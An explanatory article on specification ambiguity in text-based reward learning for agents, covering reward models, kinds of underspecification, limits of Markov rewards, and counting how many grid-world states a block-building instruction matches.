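# Specification ambiguity in text-based reward learning for agents

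## How a sentence becomes a reward

Text-based reward learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot arm or a program in a simulated world, to bring about an outcome described in writing. A person writes a sentence, a model scores how well the agent's results fit it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that score a robot's progress on a task and finds that most of them take the goal as language. Sentences are easy to encode and suit existing language models. The survey also warns that language can underspecify the physical details of a task, more so as tasks grow longer.

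That weakness is an instance of specification ambiguity, a term for every way a text goal leaves unclear which outcomes its author wants. A sentence usually fits many states of the world, and its author may have wanted only some of them.

### Reinforcement learning

The learning algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the objects and the agent are and whether the agent is holding anything. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or picking up a block. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that typically outputs a probability for each available action. An *episode* is one attempt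 at the task, from a starting state to a stopping point.

The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it two roles. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the interaction never ends. It also favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

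Training usually starts from a policy that acts roughly at random, or from one trained to copy demonstrations. The agent runs episodes while the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by a higher return than expected become more probable, and the cycle repeats. Training can take hundreds of millions of steps in a simulator.

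The agent never sees the rule behind the rewards, only the rewards for the transitions it experiences (Colas, Karch et al., 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). The intent behind a goal can therefore shape the policy only by affecting those rewards.

### A goal as a set of states

Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a set of constraints on one or more consecutive states. The constraints can be so strict that a single state meets them, or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". For a text goal, it is natural to collect all the states that make the description true. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, write this set as Γ(c), where c is the description. Γ(c) is the *satisfying set*, and the simplest reward for a text goal is a test of membership in it:

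r(s, c) = 1 if the state s is in Γ(c), and 0 otherwise.

*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) uses a reward of 0 when the agent reaches any of the many states the sentence describes, and −1 otherwise. Compared with rewards of 1 and 0, this lowers every return by the same amount in episodes of fixed length, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

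The timing of the reward varies too. Some systems give it once, at the end of the episode. Bahdanau and colleagues give a reward at every step the agent spends in a state that passes the test, which rewards both finishing early and leaving the result alone. In an episode of 45 steps with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, an agent that completes a shape at step 20 and does not disturb it gets a return of 19.0. If it completes the shape at step 30, the return is 11.1.

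Under either scheme the reward is the same for every member of Γ(c), so differences in return come from how long the agent takes to reach one. If one satisfying state is 15 steps away and another is 17, the policy that goes to the nearer one earns more, even if the author strongly prefers the other. The states the author would accept form the *intended set*, which the formula does not refer to.

### The red blocks

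In an example from Bahdanau and colleagues, an agent acts in a simulated grid of 5 × 5 cells surrounded by walls. It can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact, which means picking up the block in its cell or dropping the one it carries. It can enter a cell that holds a block only when it isn't carrying one, so blocks irrelevant to the task can still get in the way.

Suppose the grid holds four red and four blue square blocks, the same numbers as in the harder episodes of their building task, and the instruction is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". On a plain reading, three red blocks should stand in a line with the fourth beside one end of it. Both of these grids qualify (R is red, B is blue, and the drawing omits the agent):

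```
 R . . . B        . B . . .
 R . . . .        . . . . B
 R R . B .        B . . . .
 . . . . .        . . R R R
 B . . . B        . B R . .
```

The L on the left stands upright in a corner. The L on the right is rotated 90 degrees and sits against the opposite edge, and the blue blocks are in different places. The sentence is true of both grids and of hundreds of thousands of others, and the membership test gives each of them a reward of 1. A straight row of four red blocks earns 0, as does an L made of blue blocks.

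Someone who wanted the left-hand grid in particular could have specified it with an image or a demonstration. A *goal image* is a picture of the finished scene, and the reward then typically measures how closely the agent's current view resembles it. A *demonstration* is a recording of the task from start to finish, such as a person placing the four blocks one after another, so it shows the procedure as well as the end state. Zhang and colleagues note that both carry physical detail that is hard to put into words, but somebody has to produce them, and a change of camera angle or robot can make the comparison unreliable. A *text goal* needs only the sentence, but the sentence does not select one grid. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (2020) makes use of this property. Its generator turns an instruction into a specific target state and can produce a set of different targets from the same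 instruction.

### Why a model has to supply the test

A programmer could write the membership test for the red L as code that finds the four red blocks and compares their positions with a short list of patterns. Bahdanau and colleagues accept that this is feasible for such a sentence, though laborious. But a test that works for any sentence a user may type must contain a full interpreter of the language, which specifies what every word means in every possible state of the environment. For ordinary English, they argue, this amounts to solving fundamental problems of language understanding. They did program the test for a task with 990 instructions, all from a small formal grammar. For the building task, they wrote no reward function and judged the final grids of 200 evaluation episodes by eye.

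The code for the red L needs the coordinates and colours of the blocks, which a simulator can supply, but a robot in a kitchen has camera images instead. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics teams either have people label episodes by hand or tune brittle reward code through long trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) had already noted that wider use of instructions requires an automatic way to check whether the agent has carried them out.

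Language models can now write reward code. *RDA* (2026) starts with an instruction, such as "walk to the package, stand behind it and push it to the target". It splits the instruction into subtasks, writes several candidate reward functions and trains a policy on each in simulation. It then analyses the resulting behaviour and revises both the subtasks and the code. This saves the programmer work, but the language model must now decide what the sentence requires. Zhang and colleagues caution that such code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour, because it can only use the variables that the simulator exposes.

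### Reward models

A *reward model* is a learned function that scores states or behaviour and supplies the reward during training. It replaces the exact test r(s, c) with an estimate, r̂(s, c). For text goals, the reward model is usually built on a *vision-language model* (VLM), which is trained on images and text together and can score how well an image fits a sentence. One method is to convert the image and the sentence into lists of numbers and measure how closely the two lists align. Another is to ask the VLM directly whether the robot has completed the instruction.

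Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a current model of the second kind. It takes an instruction, ten frames from a video of the attempt, and the final frames from any other cameras that were running. It outputs the probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end. A cut-off turns such a probability into a reward of 1 or 0. Bahdanau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.5, while *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) sets it at 0.85 for a similar robotic reward model.

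On 135 videos from public robot datasets, RoboJev agreed with a human label 93.3% of the time. The general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus, which saw fewer frames, scored 92.6% and 94.1%. Chen began with 200 videos but excluded 65, nearly a third, because they showed no clear success or failure, so the accuracy figures cover only the cases that a person could settle. Chen also did not train a policy on the model's output, so the results are evidence about recognising success, not about what an agent learns from the scores.

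A reward model can produce a *false positive*, rewarding an outcome that was not intended, or a *false negative*, withholding reward from an outcome that was. Rewarding a straight row of red blocks is a false positive. Rewarding upright Ls but withholding reward from a turned one is a false negative if the author would have been happy with either.

Even a flawless test of Γ(c) can produce false positives, because the definitions refer to the author's intention. Suppose the author also wanted the blue blocks left in place but didn't say so in the red-block instruction. An agent that pushes them aside and builds a perfect L satisfies the sentence and receives the reward, and better recognition of Ls would not prevent this. Measurements of a reward model's accuracy can miss such cases entirely, because the people who label the test videos often work from the same sentence as the model.

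A false positive rewards the agent for the wrong outcome, and each update that follows makes the actions leading to it more likely. A false negative removes a signal the agent could have learned from, and enough of them slow or stall learning. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* therefore calls for high precision (most rewarded outcomes are real successes) and enough recall (a fair share of real successes are rewarded).

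An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much the source of the reward matters. They trained a robot arm to place a toy monkey on a towel and to pull open a drawer, using the same learning algorithm with three different sources of reward. The starting policy succeeded in 5% of trials with the monkey and 10% with the drawer. Training on rewards from a human judge raised these rates to 75% and 90%. Rewards from the team's own VLM, RoboReward 8B, raised them to 50% and 80%, and rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, to 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 10% and 75% is large. Both instructions were short and the human judge had no apparent difficulty applying them, which suggests that the weaker results with model rewards came mostly from misjudged videos and little from the wording.

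When an instruction is less clear, its wording becomes a source of error, which raises three questions. What does the text leave unspecified? How does the reward model, which must score every state the agent reaches, fill that gap? And when does raising that score lead the agent to a result nobody wanted?

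## What a description can leave open

Whether a text reward works depends on how well three sets of states match: the satisfying set Γ(c), the intended set and the *accepted set*, which contains the states that the reward model rewards. Ideally, the three sets are identical, and the agent earns a reward for exactly the outcomes the author wants.

Comparing the sets separates five cases:

| Case | How the sets compare | Example |
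|---|---|---|
| Harmless underspecification | Γ(c) has many members, and the author would accept all of them | "Build an L from red blocks", when any position and rotation will do |
| Unstated condition | The intended set is smaller than Γ(c) | The same instruction from someone who also wants the blue blocks left alone |
| Multiple readings | The description has two or more meanings, each with its own Γ(c) | "Put the bat on the shelf", in a room with a baseball bat and a toy animal |
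| Vagueness | Γ(c) has no sharp edge | "Put the red block near the blue one" |
| Grounding error | The accepted set differs from Γ(c) | The model rewards an L made of orange blocks |

Everyday English uses "ambiguous" for most of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) limits the word to expressions with more than one meaning and distinguishes it from vagueness and underspecification. In its example of underspecification, a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to one of them. The statement has one clear meaning but doesn't specify the city, which matters only to a listener who needs to know it.

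Whether an ambiguous description is harmless depends on what its author will accept as well as on its wording. If the author will accept any red L, the author loses nothing when the agent builds the nearest one, and the agent has more ways to succeed.

### Conditions the author did not state

An order for filet mignon, another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whether the meat should be cooked or raw. A diner would send raw meat back, while a butcher's customer would take it home. The satisfying set is the same in both places, but the intended set differs. A reward model given the words and the meat, but not the setting, cannot determine which intended set applies.

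In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such omissions affect language-model agents that carry out computer tasks. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six that each left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Constraints are rules about how to do the work, such as a ban on opening protected files. They scored every version against the complete task, including rules the agent had never seen. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the work and kept to the rules.

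| Constraints in the text | Work finished | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Each row covers 2,880 runs, from five models in four agent programs. The exact zero is probably partly due to the design, because the environments included tools that broke the hidden rules. The steady completion rate is more informative, because it means that anyone who checked only the stated task would have seen no problem. A reward model that works from the same text has the same limitation, although Huang and colleagues tested agents, not reward models.

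An agent can sometimes discover unstated requirements by exploring its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios in which a simple request comes with unstated requirements, such as privacy or accessibility needs, that the agent can discover this way. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

### Several meanings and unclear edges

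If "put the bat on the shelf" refers to a baseball bat but the reward model interprets it as the toy animal, an agent earns a reward for shelving the toy and nothing for shelving the baseball bat. The agent could satisfy both readings by shelving both objects, but the instruction's author might not want that either.

A vague word has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on vagueness, treats "tall" as "taller than t", where the language leaves the threshold t open and speakers set it differently. In its example, the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A person of 185 cm then counts as tall with a probability of 0.84, and a person of 175 cm with a probability of 0.16. The probability rises smoothly with height, so there is no exact height at which "tall" begins.

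A reward model that outputs only 1 or 0 must set a cut-off for "near", although the word has no exact boundary. Because of discounting, an agent carrying the red block towards the blue one earns more reward by dropping it at the first distance that passes than by going closer. Training therefore tends to produce borderline cases of "near", which are the ones people disagree about.

The same entry calls vagueness a form of ambiguity in which the alternative meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The two meanings of "bat" are far apart. "Above" is a hard case because it has alternatives of both kinds. Bahdanau and colleagues ran into it in their grid world, where they had to decide whether a block in the top-right corner is above a block in the bottom-left corner. In this drawing, B is a blue square:

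```
 h h c h h
 h h d h h
 . . B . .
 . . . . .
 . . . . .
```

"Put a red circle above the blue square" could mean that the circle must be at d, directly above the square, or that it can be at any of the ten lettered cells, since all of them are higher than the square. Bahdanau and colleagues chose the narrower reading and describe the choice as arbitrary. Their reward model had to learn it from examples of finished states.

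Every position that fits the narrow reading also fits the wide one, so the two possible mistakes have different effects. If the author meant "directly above" and the model applies the wide reading, it rewards nine unwanted positions. If the author meant "anywhere higher" and the model applies the narrow reading, it doesn't reward nine good positions, but it never rewards a bad one.

"Above" is vague for cells off to the side. A circle two rows up and one column across is a better example of "above" than a circle one row up and two columns across, but there is no exact cell at which the word stops applying. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) scores spatial words such as "in front of" with a fixed rule that counts anything in the half of space around the central direction. The paper acknowledges that the regions people use match neither such halves nor 90-degree quadrants,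 and that they vary with the person and the situation. If the author of the instruction explains that "above" need not mean "touching", that still doesn't settle how far to the side the circle may be.

### Grounding errors

A grounding error is a misjudgement about whether the description is true of a state. Warm light might lead the model to classify orange blocks as red. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a review of 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents. They separate the role language plays in a system, such as specifying the task, from the evidence that its content fits the surroundings. They warn that a system can state the task clearly without having matched the words to the scene.

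Whether a reward model has made a grounding error depends on how the instruction is read. If the model rejects a circle that is higher than the reference object but off to one side, it is right if "above" means "directly above" and wrong if "above" means "anywhere higher". Bahdanau and colleagues could compare their model with a programmed test because they had decided beforehand what the instructions meant. Without that step, an error count would combine cases where the model misperceived the scene with cases where it interpreted the words differently.

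### Instructions about a course of events

A set of end states can't fully capture some instructions. "Carry the soup to the table without spilling" also restricts what happens on the way. If the agent spills some soup and wipes the floor, the final scene may look the same as after a clean delivery, and a model that scores only the last image would then reward both. "One at a time" and "stay out of the kitchen" pose the same problem. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided it by using only commands that describe goal states.

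One remedy is to score a recording of the whole episode. Another is to add a record of the past to the state, such as a flag that switches on when soup hits the floor. The satisfying set then contains the states where the bowl is on the table and the flag is off. A penalty at the moment of spilling can also work if it outweighs what the agent gains by hurrying.

For some goals, though, no reward of the usual form is adequate. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain why, using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is a reward function, which assigns numbers to experiences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards acquire meaning when they are added up into returns, which rank policies from better to worse. A text goal is therefore translated twice, first from words into numbers and then from numbers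 into a preference over policies. The five cases concern the first translation, but the second also has a limit.

The simplest preference divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markov reward can always express such a division. A Markov reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They required every acceptable policy to earn the same, highest possible return from the starting state, and every other policy to earn less. They proved that for some combinations of an environment and a set of acceptable policies, no Markov reward meets this requirement. Abel and Ho informally restate this as a result about every finite environment, which the 2021 theorem does not establish.

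"Always move in the same direction" is an example, on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short argument that no Markov reward singles them out:

1. Suppose "always left" and "always up" both earn the highest possible return, wherever the agent starts.
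2. Then moving left and moving up are both best actions in every cell.
3. A policy that moves left in some cells and up in others also takes a best action everywhere, so it earns the same return.
4. That policy zigzags, which the instruction rules out.

The difficulty disappears if the state also records the direction of the first move, because a reward can then penalise any departure from it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple procedure for constructing states can resolve one of the counterexamples. Another solution is to use a reward made of several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Abel and Ho also list temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", among the goal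 languages that can express more than a Markov reward.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward, using small random environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another. However, random sets of policies are a poor model of what people ask for, and a goal such as the red L depends only on where the blocks are now.

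They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all. This matters when people reuse a task description in a new environment.

### What people leave out

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied how much ordinary instructions leave open. They showed 50 students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, sorting food by colour and clearing away toys. The students, who saw no task names or sample instructions, wrote what they would naturally say to ask another person to do each task. This produced 750 instructions. Xu and Wu chose a human listener because people may become unnaturally literal when they address a robot.

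They divided each task into K events, each with an action, an object and a destination. A task therefore has 3K components, and three measures compare an instruction with them:

- *Coverage* is the share of the components that the instruction expresses at all, either directly or through a description that the listener must match to the scene.
- *Groundedness* is the share that the instruction specifies directly.
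- *Decomposition* is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction distinguishes, divided by K.

For example, a task might require moving a banana, an apple and a pear into a bowl, with the instruction "put the fruit in the bowl". The instruction expresses all nine components (an action, an object and a destination for each fruit), so coverage is 1. The listener must look at the scene to identify the fruit, so only the three actions and three destinations are direct, and groundedness is 6/9, or 0.67. The instruction describes the three manipulations as one, so decomposition is 1/3.

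The students' instructions left more open as the tasks grew:

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The number of events at least tripled between the shortest and longest tasks, while the instructions grew by about 74%. The share of components missing from the text rose from 5% to 26%. The share the listener had to find in the scene (coverage minus groundedness) rose from 6% to 47%.

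The wording of the instructions depended on more than the number of events. When no common rule covered the events, 63% of the instructions listed them one by one, compared with 12% when a rule such as "all the black objects" was available. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as clearing a surface, 55% of the instructions stated the purpose or a general effect and left the physical goal to the listener.

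Some of these omissions are details the writer doesn't care about rather than unstated conditions. Someone who writes "put the mug away" may be happy with any cupboard, in which case the missing destination is harmless underspecification. Xu and Wu compared each instruction with the events in the video but did not ask which other outcomes the writer would have accepted, so their data show how much people leave open without showing how much of it they care about.

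### What the omissions cost robot policies

Xu and Wu then varied the instructions for 120 simulated tasks while keeping the physical tasks the same. They tested three robot policies, each of which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, with ten attempts for every combination of task and instruction. The strongest policy, π0.5, produced these results (the examples are illustrative):

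| Instruction | Example | Success | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Put the banana in the bowl" | 38.0% | – |
| Object and destination described through the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the dish on the left" | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Outcome stated, action left out | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Object and destination left out | "Put it away" | 26.9% | 11.1 |
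| Only a purpose stated | "I need space to work here" | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| Several events under one verb | "Put the banana and the apple in the bowl" | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Several events described as a set | "Put all the fruit in the bowl" | 13.1% | 10.4 |

The last two rows cover only tasks with several events. With complete instructions, the success rate on those tasks was 23.5%, and the losses in these rows are measured from that lower figure.

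A regression for each of the three policies estimated how much a single omission lowered the success rate. Omitting a component that the policy only had to find in the scene lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Omitting an action, object or destination lowered it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and each event that the instruction did not separate from the others lowered it by 4.4 to 5.2 points. Listing events separately was also what the students did least in long tasks, where decomposition fell to 0.21.

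Missing information may explain only part of the drop in success when events are merged. Xu and Wu gave another of the policies, π0-FAST, complete commands for tasks with several events. When they issued the commands one at a time instead of all at once, success rose from 8.2% to 19.5%, although the text contained no new information. They attribute the gain to the training data, which consist mostly of short commands for a single event.

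These experiments all test policies, which have to carry out the instruction, rather than reward models, which only have to judge the result. "The banana should be in the bowl" omits the action, which lowers a policy's performance by 4.5 points, but it contains all the information needed to judge the final image. "I need space to work here" gives neither a policy nor a reward model a definite target. The losses are therefore not estimates of how often a reward model would err. The human data apply more directly, because a reward model that takes instructions from ordinary users will have to score outcomes against sentences like those the students wrote.

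## How many states one description matches

Xu and Wu measured the share of a task's components that an instruction leaves out. A more direct measure is the number of outcomes that still fit the words. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) does this for chart requests by counting the distinct programs that satisfy a request. For a text goal, the count is the size of Γ(c), which can be computed exactly in a small grid world.

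### Counting the Ls

A smaller version of the red-block example keeps the arithmetic short. The 5 × 5 grid now holds three red blocks and two blue ones. Blocks of the same colour are interchangeable, and the agent's own position doesn't count as part of the state. The instruction is still "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A compact L of three blocks fills a 2 × 2 square except for one cell, so it comes in four versions:

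```
 R .     . R     R R     R R
 R R     R R     R .     . R
```

The count takes five steps:

1. A 2 × 2 square fits on the grid in 4 × 4 = 16 positions.
2. Each square contains four Ls, one for each cell that can be empty, and no L belongs to two squares. That makes 16 × 4 = 64 Ls.
3. Three identical blocks can occupy 25 cells in (25 × 24 × 23) / 6 = 2,300 ways.
4. The two blue blocks can then occupy any two of the 22 cells that remain, in (22 × 21) / 2 = 231 ways.
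5. Γ(c) therefore contains 64 × 231 = 14,784 states, out of 2,300 × 231 = 531,300.

The sentence excludes about 97% of all states, and 14,784 are left.

### Information in bits

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned this kind of count into a measure of how much a sentence conveys. They call the set of complete descriptions of the world in which a sentence holds its *range*, which for a text goal is Γ(c). The smaller the range, the more information the sentence carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the formula for the case where all states are equally likely:

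information = log₂(1/p), where p is the share of states in which the sentence is true.

Each bit of information in a description halves the number of states it matches. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 states. "Person a is female" is true in 32 of them, so it carries 1 bit. "Person a is a young man and person b is a young woman" is true in only 4, so it carries 4 bits.

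For the compact L, p is 64/2,300, so the sentence supplies log₂(35.9) = 5.17 bits. Specifying one exact state would take log₂(531,300) = 19.02 bits, so the sentence leaves 13.85 bits undetermined. The agent still ends in one particular state, so something else determines those bits, such as the starting positions, the discount factor or chance events in training.

Both figures are higher for the original scene, which has four red and four blue blocks. The L formed by the red blocks has eight versions, counting mirror images, and each fits in 12 positions. The blue blocks can occupy the other 21 cells in 5,985 ways, so 96 × 5,985 = 574,560 states match. The sentence supplies 7.0 bits, because four blocks rarely form an L by chance, but leaves 19.1 bits undetermined.

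Carnap and Bar-Hillel excluded from their theory the information that a sender intends to convey, so the instruction supplies 5.17 bits whether its author would accept any red L or only one in the top-left corner. More information is not always better. If the grid held only two red blocks, no state would match the instruction, and the formula would assign it infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence and described a contradiction as "too informative to be true". An agent given such an instruction would never earn a reward from an accurate test.

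### How small changes in wording move the count

"L-like" does not settle whether the arms must be solid. On a looser reading, three blocks can mark the corner and the two ends of a larger L:

```
 R . . . .
 . . . . .
 R . . R .
 . . . . .
 . . . . .
```

The corner block can be in any of 25 cells, with one of the others in the same row (4 choices) and the last in the same column (4 choices). That gives 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 placements. If both arms must have the same length, there are 120 placements (64 with the shortest arms, then 36, 16 and 4 as the arms get longer).

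Adding "the blue blocks stay put" instead reduces the number of matching states. It also makes the matching states depend on where the two blue blocks start, because the L must now avoid their cells. A corner cell belongs to 3 of the 64 compact Ls, any other edge cell to 6, and an inner cell to 12. Two blue blocks in opposite corners therefore rule out 6 Ls and leave 58, while two in inner cells that no single L can cover rule out 24 and leave 40. Other starting positions leave between 40 and 58.

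| What the instruction requires | Matching states | Bits supplied | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| L with arms of any length, gaps allowed | 92,400 | 2.52 | 16.50 |
| L with equal arms, gaps allowed | 27,720 | 4.26 | 14.76 |
| Compact L | 14,784 | 5.17 | 13.85 |
| Compact L, blue blocks stay put | 40 to 58 | 13.16 to 13.70 | 5.32 to 5.86 |
| One exact state | 1 | 19.02 | 0 |

The five words about the blue blocks add at least 8 bits, more than the whole instruction about the L provides. An author who omits such a condition therefore leaves out more information than the instruction contains.

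On a physical table, nothing stays exactly in place, so the condition needs a tolerance. The automatic checks in *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of how robot models follow instructions, allow objects that the goal doesn't mention to move by at most 4 mm and turn by at most 3°.

### The 390 million goal states

Bahdanau and colleagues made a similar count for their building task, GridLU-Arrangements. The task has nine words for arrangements of four blocks. An instruction uses one of these words either alone or with one of three colours, which makes 9 × 4 = 36 instructions. They report that these instructions together refer to 390 million correct goal states.

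The figure comes from a table in the paper's appendix. It starts with the number of positions for each arrangement on the 5 × 5 grid:

| Arrangement | Positions |
|---|---|
| Square | 16 |
| Line | 40 |
| Dline (a diagonal line) | 8 |
| Triangle | 48 |
| Circle | 9 |
| Eel | 48 |
| Snake | 48 |
| Connected | 200 |
| Disconnected | 17 |
| Total | 434 |

Four more factors multiply this total. The blocks in the arrangement have one of 3 colours, the agent can be in any of 25 cells, the four irrelevant blocks can occupy the other 21 cells in 5,985 ways, and they have one of the 2 remaining colours:

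434 × 3 × 25 × 5,985 × 2 = 389,623,500.

A single instruction that names a colour therefore matches between 2.4 million states (for the diagonal line) and 59.9 million (for "connected").

The total is inexact. A straight line of four fits in 20 positions, not 40, since each of the five rows and five columns has room for two. The table also appears to count each state twice, once under a specific word and once under a general one. The 200 positions for "connected" are the sum of those for the square, line, triangle, eel and snake, and the 17 for "disconnected" are the sum of those for the diagonal line and the circle. Without the double counting, the table's own figures would give about 195 million different states.

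The count for "disconnected" also depends heavily on how the word is read. Four blocks can occupy the grid in 12,650 ways, and in 228 of these they join edge to edge in one piece. In ordinary English, "disconnected" could describe the other 12,422. Only 17 count in the task, because its example states came from a generator that only moved, rotated, mirrored and recoloured a few drawn shapes.

None of these corrections makes the set small enough to list for a reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 example states, about 0.03% of the published total, so it had to judge nearly all states by generalising.

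### What the number depends on

The number of matching states depends on what the description of a state includes. Adding the agent's position in the small example multiplies the matching states by 25, to 369,600, although the instruction is no more ambiguous than before. The instruction still supplies the same number of bits of information, because the total number of states also grows by a factor of 25. Bits are therefore the better measure when state descriptions contain irrelevant detail, but they too depend on which differences between states the description records. If it records only whether the red blocks form an L, there are two possible states, and if both are equally likely, the same instruction supplies 1 bit instead of 5.17.

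The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general problem for Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory of semantic information. If the theory covers all the sentences of English, there are infinitely many possible worlds. Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem by working only with small formal languages.

Robots face the same problem because positions vary continuously. Röder and colleagues call the mapping from goal states to instructions in robotics "∞-to-one". A volume or probability must therefore replace the count of matching states. Suppose a blue block stands at the centre of a round table with a radius of 50 cm, and the instruction is "put the red block within 10 cm of the blue one". If the red block is equally likely to be at any point on the table, the probability that it satisfies the instruction is (10/50)² = 4%, so the instruction gives 4.6 bits of information. If it is equally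 likely to be at any distance from the centre, the probability is 10/50 = 20%, and the instruction gives 2.3 bits. Neither assumption is more correct in general, so a figure in bits means little unless the assumed probabilities are stated.

For an open-ended scene, even a probability may be impossible to compute exactly. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) gives a robot an underspecified task in an unfamiliar environment and treats the task as a hidden set of goal states. The method approximates what the robot should believe, because tracking this exactly is intractable when the states are continuous and there is no fixed list of objects.

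Many matching states may also be impossible to reach. If one red block is fixed in a corner of the small grid, only 3 of the 64 compact Ls remain possible, although the instruction and Γ(c) stay the same. Bahdanau and colleagues tested such a change by making all red squares immovable after training on instructions about spatial relations. Nearly every instruction was still achievable, but some of the solutions the agent had learned no longer worked. Its success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the reward model unchanged raised it to 69.3%.

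### The effective number of outcomes

The size of Γ(c) is the maximum number of different correct results, but an agent may produce far fewer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *What Is a Clarification?* for language models that answer questions. A question's *world ambiguity* is the number of correct answers it has, and its *model-realizable ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a given model can produce. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one correct answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. Larger models produced more of the correct answers, but even the strongest produced far fewer than the full number.

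For an agent, the simplest measure is the number of different end states it produces, but this gives a rare accident the same weight as a habit. The *effective number of outcomes* corrects for that. If pᵢ is the share of episodes that end in state i, the calculation has two steps:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = e^H

H is the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the episodes are spread over the end states. The result is the number of equally common outcomes that would have the same entropy. Suppose an agent receives the L instruction 100 times from the same starting grid and ends in four different states, A to D:

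| Episodes ending in A, B, C, D | Different outcomes | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) used this formula for an agent that picks among 50 learned skills. When the agent picked each skill with equal probability, the effective number of skills was 50. When it also learned how often to pick each skill, the effective number fell by a factor of ten.

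An agent trained on a text reward can end up near the bottom row. Discounting favours the member of Γ(c) that is quickest to reach, so the agent has little reason to vary its result from a fixed start. If the starting grid changes between episodes, the quickest L changes too, and the effective number rises even though the agent is just as predictable from any given start. A fair measurement therefore uses the same start in every episode. It also needs many episodes, because 100 episodes cannot give an effective number above 100.

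An agent that scatters the blocks at random would also score high. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) addresses this problem in language model reasoning by letting only correct attempts contribute to the entropy, but the resulting figure mixes variety with the success rate. An agent that builds the same L in half its episodes and fails in the rest gets an entropy of 0.35, while one that builds that L every time gets 0. Reporting the success rate separately, and the effective number for successful episodes only, avoids this.

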